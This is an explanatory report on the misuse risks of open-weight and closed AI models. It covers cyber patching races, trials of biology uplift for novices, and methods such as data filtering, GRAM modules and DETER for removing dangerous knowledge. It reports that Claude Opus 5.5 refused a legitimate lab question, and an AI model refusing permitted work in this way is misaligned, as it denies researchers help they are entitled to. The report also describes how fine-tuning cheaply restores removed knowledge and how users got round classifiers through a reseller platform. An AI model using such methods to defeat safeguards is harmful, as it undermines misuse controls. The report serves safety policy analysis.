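A developer can give its strongest model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Trusted organisations in Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI has a comparable project called Daybreak. Anthropic also restricts Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen describe this model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

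Early access to AI models can help defenders find and fix security flaws. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 for Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made as many fixes in 30 days as in the previous 14 months.

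A head start helps only if defenders finish in time, which means installing the fixes as well as finding the flaws. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a mathematical model. Selected defenders get an AI model now, and everyone else gets it after a window of τ years. Meanwhile, capable attackers look for a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a rival's release. Defenders finish their repairs at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. If both times are random and independent, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment, then

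chance that defenders finish first = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. The table applies the formula to three invented repair speeds. Five months is roughly the head start defenders had with Mythos Preview.

| Average time to finish repairs | Five-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 92% | 93% |
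| Three months | 71% | 80% |
| One year | 29% | 44% |

Defenders who repair quickly gain almost nothing from a longer window. Slow defenders gain more, but even with an unlimited window, those who need a year would finish first only about half the time (1 / 1.95, or 51%), because attackers would find another route. Speeding up repairs from a year to three months helps them far more than extending the window from five months to twelve. A software developer's post on jyn.dev, *a year to fix security*, reaches a similar view without the mathematics, arguing that AI can now find and fix the flaws and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

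The formula covers a single typical repair and assumes that the repair works and that nobody leaks the model. Firefox had one of the best head starts of any software, with a skilled team, early access and frequent updates, but in October GLM-5.3 still found a flaw the team had missed. Mozilla may have introduced that flaw after its big search in the spring, in which case developers would have to keep searching for as long as they keep changing their code. Either way, early access reduces the number of flaws but does not eliminate them.

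Early access also leaves out everyone the developer does not choose. A browser maker is an obvious choice, but a local hospital is not, and the volunteer who maintains a small program used inside thousands of other products may not be either. These defenders do not benefit until a fix reaches them, and they have to trust an AI company to decide whose software is critical.

### When equal access helps the defender

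According to CBS News, the companies that signed the July letter supporting open weights argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open release favours attackers, because they need only one successful exploit while defenders have to guard against every exploit. Both arguments treat attackers as a single group.

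Commey separates sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, such as petty criminals without money or connections. With his illustrative rates, a year after a developer withholds a model, about 61% of sophisticated attackers but only 50% of ordinary defenders would have found a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore give new access to 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders, which helps the defenders more. But opportunistic attackers would have found almost no substitutes, so release would give nearly all of them new access. Commey does not claim to have measured these rates, and each of the policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. The distinction is still useful because it means that withholding a model most hinders the least capable criminals, who are also the most likely to attack targets with weak defences.

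How well those defences work depends heavily on how fast the target can be repaired. Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because flaws were hard to find. An attacker could spend months looking for one, while the defender had to look everywhere. If a model finds flaws easily, the maker of a program can look everywhere too, and fix what it finds before release. The argument is convincing for a browser, which has a wealthy maker and updates itself on most computers, so one repair protects nearly everyone within days.

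Most companies patch more slowly. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched, according to Axios. Security staff often have to test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require them to shut something down. Such a company gains little from a model that finds new flaws, because it is already behind on the old ones, while criminals gain a great deal from a model that turns a published patch into an attack within two days. Until companies patch faster, giving attackers and defenders equal access to these models probably leaves companies worse off.

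Old systems are even harder to defend, because there may be nobody writing patches for them. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. Open models would suit this, since the owner of an old system could run one on site without sending private code to anyone. But some equipment, such as an old hospital scanner or a factory controller, can't be changed safely or at all. Its owners can only keep it off the internet, and having the same model as the attacker would not make them any safer.

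Attempts are getting cheaper for both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got much less far. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the security company Semgrep, reports a search for one common type of flaw that cost $0.15 for each real flaw GLM-5.3 found and $1.04 for each one Claude Opus 4.8 found. Scanning this cheap benefits organisations that could never afford professional security testing.

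Defenders have to do more than attackers with each result a model produces. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a cheap model can raise the total cost of defence if it produces more false alarms, since someone has to check every one. An attacker can test exploits by running them, discard those that fail, and reuse those that work. If an exploit that cost $1,000 to build reached a million people with outdated browsers, it would cost a tenth of a cent per victim. An automatic update can protect people just as cheaply, but a company that tests and installs updates by hand pays for that work each time.

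## Biological weapons

Researchers can't safely rehearse a biological attack from start to finish the way they can test a model's hacking skills on a simulated network. Instead, they study parts of the process by giving models exams, observing people doing harmless laboratory work and reviewing records from closed services. Most of this evidence comes from closed models, so judging open models requires some extrapolation.

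### From intention to weapon

Someone who wants a biological weapon has to choose an agent, obtain or make it, grow it, keep it stable, test it and release it. According to Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, a model can help most with the early research and planning. It can find obscure facts and connect ideas from different fields faster than a person searching the literature. It may also be able to suggest why an experiment failed. The rest is mostly physical work, which takes materials, equipment and practice.

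Olvera's main argument is that every step has to succeed. If a project has seven steps, and each works with probability p independently of the others, then

chance of success = p⁷

If a project has seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds 0.8% of the time. A model that raised one step to 90% would increase this to only 1.4%, which is why Olvera expects unskilled people to keep failing. But a model that raised every step to 70% would increase it to 8.2%. Modest help with every step is therefore more dangerous than a lot of help with planning alone. Real steps are also not independent, and a patient person can repeat one that fails.

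Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades. Biologists also rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory training to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette a small amount of liquid correctly.

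Models have extensive textbook knowledge and now also do well on written questions about practical problems. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who used models scored 28%, far below the models' scores alone.

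The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks done on a computer. It estimated that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* (2026) puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong.

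### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open models than a test of the public services would have been.

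The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

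| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Average forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the companion survey, which collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasters expected models to more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no significant difference.

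The models may still have had an effect. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More detailed measures mostly favoured the models. Participants who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

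Making a weapon would be harder than these tasks in several ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the rules also barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and a determined offender could take longer than the eight weeks they had.

### Later models and trained users

The obvious explanation for the result is that the novices lacked laboratory skill, which no chat model could give them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another. A team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial could turn out differently if bad advice was a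 large part of the problem, though accurate advice does not ensure success in the lab.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models appeared while this one was under way. For a closed model, the delay between trials may be tolerable, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. The organiser acknowledges that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. The developer of an open model therefore needs the evidence before release, but typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing the model and releasing it.

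The trial is even less informative about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and do the physical work themselves. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method for copying DNA, and the model introduced a novel mechanism over several rounds of experiments. Models are worse at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records, and the best agent met about 41% of the criteria for the choice the laboratory had made. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. A trained user could supply such hints, so experts may get much more from these models than novices do.

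### How open-weight models do in biology

OpenAI and SecureBio tested gpt-oss in 2025, and the newer comparisons of open and closed models mostly concern ordinary science. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory methods, Claude Opus and GPT models did better than open models on staining and imaging. Models in general did worse on tasks that required an expert's intuition.

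In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and a colleague asked several models one question about preparing clinical samples. The colleague, an expert in the technique, graded the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85%, with both models at their highest settings, and the answer from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A single question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but it illustrates how strict safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers and why some of them turn to open models.

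This evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous biology. But it is hard to assume from it that open models are far behind in the knowledge a trained biologist would use.

### Known weapons, novel weapons and specialised models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

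Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5, but said it was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on exercises in which people probed the model's strategic judgement and expert ideas. These exercises are slow and their results depend on who takes part, so a developer of open models would struggle to repeat them before every release.

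Lack of hands-on experience is a bigger obstacle for novices making known weapons than for expert teams making new ones. An open model at CB-1 would mainly increase the number of people who could attempt to make a known weapon. An open model at CB-2 would give capable teams, including those working for governments, expertise they might not be able to hire.

Specialised biological models matter more for the second kind of danger. Chat models learn mainly from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot, while biological design tools learn from data such as genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones, usually without explaining how to make them. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These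 tools can be small, so size and training cost are poor guides to their danger. They depend heavily on good data, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that data shortages will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of either kind of model before release.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not allege that they meant any harm.

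The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models.

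In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to two of its weakest, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took roughly an hour to draft a whole grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it, because the research aimed to weaken a virus.

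The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with possible uses in medicine. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot separate good from bad intentions in advanced research, and that developers should offer such capabilities only to vetted users. That conclusion suits Anthropic commercially, since it sells closed models. It has also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the cases.

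The disclosure is stronger evidence of demand for Claude than of danger. Anthropic itself says the disclosure does not show an imminent threat. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The effort some researchers made to access Claude suggests they found it more useful, for at least part of their work, than the open models they could have used freely.

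These discoveries were possible partly because Claude is a closed service, as CBS News points out. Anthropic needed a blocked request to alert it, account records to connect the users, and conversations to show what they were doing. In the first case, Anthropic could see the code the platform used to redirect requests to other models, but a model run privately would have left its developer nothing to examine. Outside investigators can sometimes find misuse by other means. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including DeepSeek's, for purposes such as designing explosives. Such investigations are slower and depend on reaching the people involved or their associates.

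### The argument from material limits

Eiras and colleagues argue that people's real-world resources limit how much harm an open model can add.

1. The harm a model does depends on who uses it and what resources they have.
2. Chemicals, equipment and weapons are hard to acquire, and a model cannot supply them.
3. A person may already have other sources of information, such as the web, or may pay little attention to the model's answers.
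4. An open model therefore adds little to what people can do.

They do not mention laboratory skill here, but Olvera's account of tacit knowledge naturally extends the second premise to cover it. The trial supports this extended premise for novices using mid-2025 models.

The second premise is weaker for people who already work in a laboratory. Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher's group probably had physical access to the virus. For such a group, time or specialist knowledge may be scarcer than materials. Policy also affects how hard materials are to get. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

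Skill may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

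Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for written tasks. Even a small increase in an attacker's chance of success could matter in an estimate of marginal risk, because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

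### The argument from slow defence

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the idea that broad access to powerful models must help defenders more than attackers, using biology as his example. His argument, with one implied premise added, is as follows:

1. Sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic-level weapons, using widely available materials.
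2. Defending against such a weapon would take years at best, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.
3. Broad access would give attackers and defenders the same models at about the same time.
4. Broad access would therefore favour the attackers.

Amodei offers this as a worry and says that testing before release should settle the question. Eiras and colleagues would reject his first premise, and the trial gives no reason to think that the models of 2025 satisfied it. The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and Transformer also reports that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. In an earlier essay, Amodei answers that a powerful model could give the expertise to malicious people of average ability. This is possible, but it assumes that the model can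 make up for a lack of skill as well as a lack of knowledge.

The second premise is stronger, though it overlooks defences that can be ready before an attack. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, and governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. The first Covid-19 vaccines were also approved within a year of the virus's genome becoming public. Making and distributing enough doses took much longer, and better AI models would not remove all of that work. Vaccinating a population would therefore still take longer than fixing a browser, whose maker can send an update to most users within days.

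The third premise leaves out vetted access, which could give the best models to defenders without making them available to everyone. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps Amodei's case against broad access, although Anthropic's disclosure shows that unauthorized users can reach closed models through resellers.

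### What would decide between them

The most useful measurement would be a new laboratory trial with three groups of novices: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an equally capable open model with its refusals removed. The difference between the last two groups would show how much open release adds to what novices can do. If that difference stayed near zero as models improved, it would support Eiras and colleagues, while a steep rise would support Amodei's first premise.

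Such a trial would need more participants than the first one to detect a moderate effect. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. About 80 per group would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and METR says most of the costs are fixed, so money is probably less of an obstacle than finding people who can run the new trial.

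A second trial would need trained biologists, since they are the least limited by materials and skill. It would be harder to recruit for and score, and METR wants researchers to begin piloting designs now. Neither trial would test whether people can get the materials, so researchers would also have to measure how reliably suppliers catch suspicious orders.

Testing Amodei's second premise requires measuring how quickly defenders can respond. Health agencies could run exercises, with and without the best models, to measure how long it takes to detect an unfamiliar disease, produce a countermeasure and get it to most of the population. If models shortened the attackers' work from years to months but left the manufacturing and distribution of countermeasures as slow as before, his conclusion would hold even though both sides had the same models.

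## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Larger trials would show how much open models help people who want a biological weapon. Developers can also try to reduce that help by limiting the dangerous knowledge in a model before they release it. How long this protection lasts depends on the model's tamper resistance, meaning how much further training or other alteration it takes to restore the removed knowledge.

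### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A little more training on a related task brings those abilities back into use.

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. One of the best, circuit breaking, trains the model until dangerous text produces activity inside the network unrelated to what it produced before, while the activity produced by harmless text stays much the same. The model then seems ignorant of the subject. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone such methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes far fewer.

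Data filtering removes selected material from the training data and aims to keep the model from ever learning a subject. An attacker would then have to teach the model that subject, because there would be no existing knowledge to revive.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this idea. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, built a filter that works as follows:

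1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. Software searches every training document for these terms. About 91.6% of the documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates whether each document really concerns dangerous biology or only shares its vocabulary.
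4. Documents that score above a threshold stay out of the training set.

Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model. However, O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they used the keyword list alone for most of the filtering. For both filtered versions, they removed every pretraining document that contained two or more listed terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents, and many were harmless. The versions differed only in a later stage of training on more carefully chosen text. At that stage, they removed 9.36% of documents for the strict version using the keyword list alone, and 4.96% for the milder version using the classifier as well.

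The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. It tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. It also attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best unlearning methods withstood. The team found no damage to unrelated abilities from filtering.

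The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by pasting a scientific paper into a request or connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. People who run an open model can always connect it to the web, so filtering probably hinders novices more than trained biologists, who know which papers to look for.

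Fine-tuning a model for ten thousand steps is also fairly cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor and costs roughly $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. A larger model would cost more to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, 15 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have in total. If the same amount of text were enough, the attack would cost around $750, although the attacker would also need access to machines that can hold the whole model. These requirements would stop many individuals but not an organised group.

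The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak. The unfiltered one answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would have got a quarter. A frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer may not discover that its filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and could then have to start again.

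Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole fields can give durable protection, but that filtering out narrow scientific topics, or simple tendencies such as producing toxic text, does not. They also cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering some biology out of the training data was ineffective. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed.

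### A removable module for each subject

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to give only vetted laboratories access to virology knowledge would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

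GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The model trains on general text in the usual way. When it trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but training updates the module more often than the general weights and sometimes freezes the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, and the developer can remove most of that knowledge after training by deleting the module.

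One training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, because each module can be kept or deleted. Producing the same 16 versions by filtering the training data would take 16 runs. A developer could publish the version with no modules and offer the full model to vetted users through a service. People with the published weights could not switch a deleted module back on, because the file would not contain that module's weights.

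Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much dangerous knowledge remains. They compare the loss of each version of the model, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, with that of a baseline model trained on all the data.

compute ratio = share of its training the baseline needed to reach the same loss

Suppose the baseline trained on 100 billion tokens. If a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 50 billion tokens, the model's compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that deleting the module had removed no virology knowledge.

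Models learn fastest at the start of training, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half the knowledge is gone. If loss were proportional to the completed share of training raised to the power −0.1, the baseline's loss would be only about 7% higher halfway through training than at the end, but 58% higher after 1% of training. A removal that left a ratio of 0.5 would therefore be weak, and a developer should aim for a much lower ratio.

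The team's most realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, recovered almost to the baseline level after fine-tuning.

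Deleting GRAM's virology module removed more virology knowledge than filtering did when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing the labels from half of the training data, as might happen when a classifier overlooks documents. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology in the general training set. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with all its modules active, so the virology module can still absorb much of it. This could be GRAM's most useful property, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

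Roland and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Measured by compute ratio, larger models fell further behind their baselines after losing a module and recovered less when fine-tuned. In absolute terms, however, they were still better at the deleted subject than the smaller models. This makes the trend less reassuring, because a would-be attacker cares about how much the model can do.

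Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a real task. Nobody has yet worked out how to make a GRAM model follow instructions, as every commercial chat model must. Instruction training could matter a great deal if it taught the general weights some of the knowledge meant for the modules.

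### Training against a subject

Filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't slow the model's learning if someone later trains it on that knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi of EPFL (November 2026) tried to do both, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

They removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from a set of educational web pages and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step in the opposite direction, which adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

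| Weights in the model | Filtering alone (millions of tokens) | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. The side effects were small. On biology questions, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, DETER raised the loss by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The improvement with model size is also encouraging, because unlearning after training showed no such trend.

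However, even twenty times as much fine-tuning is still a small amount. The 2.09 million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, or about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, that much fine-tuning takes less than a minute on one modern graphics processor. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute amounts are small and that every method they tested failed within the limits of their attack. In a longer attack, DETER still did better than ordinary filtering on medical questions, but no longer did better than a finer filter that removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

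These token counts also can't be compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can improve at this partly by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions. DETER might add just as much resistance to a filtered model of a useful size, or very little. Finding out would require an experiment on a larger model with a truly hazardous subject.

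### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering matters even more for specialised biological models, because developers usually publish their weights and have few other safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, for example, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested how well such filtering works on protein language models. These models learn by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

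The team, which included researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio, trained versions of the widely used model ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and larger models lost more. Enlarging the model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised its score on the effects of viral mutations by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when they were filtered out. On non-viral proteins, enlarging the model raised scores by almost exactly the same amount with or without filtering.

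The average hides large differences between virus families. Most of the drop was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest model's score on the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018. Filtering tended to lower scores most on the families that the unfiltered models scored best on, so it may do little where a model was already poor. A developer that checked only the average could wrongly believe that the filter had protected against influenza.

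Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their training data, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the team's prices for computing time, the fine-tuning cost about $1.50 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. This rising cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but most biological models are small, and anyone can download most of the relevant sequences from public databases.

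The team did not include the cost of finding and preparing the data, which it argues is reasonable for proteins but may not be for other subjects. A model trained on data without viral proteins did not learn to predict the missing families from the others, so an attacker needs the missing data. Restricting access to sequences from the most dangerous viruses could therefore protect open models better than filtering alone, though it can't help with sequences that are already public. Maiwald and colleagues measured only predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how much a drop in such a score reduces the danger of an attack.

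### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments used small models unsuited to serious work. Moonshot removed dangerous material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, and published a measurement of the effect, which developers rarely do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's announcement, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, as a launch post rather than a technical report, but praises its frank account of how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

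Moonshot found hacking material in its later training text and its reinforcement learning environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed this material but kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a similar version with the material left in and compared the two on xdev-bench-hard, its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The version with the material scored 90.5% and the published one 81.0%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

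The removal therefore took away 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points the model would otherwise have gained, about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. When scores are this close to the top of a test, differences can be larger on harder tasks, so a more difficult test would give a more informative comparison.

IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists the published model's results on two such tests, but doesn't list results for the version without the removal.

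| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 20.7% | 15.0% | 34.5% | 42.4% |

Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the open model that had broken into Firefox. K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro meets that aim, since closed models scored higher. But the aim allows Moonshot to publish a much better hacking tool than people could previously download, and an even better one whenever closed models improve.

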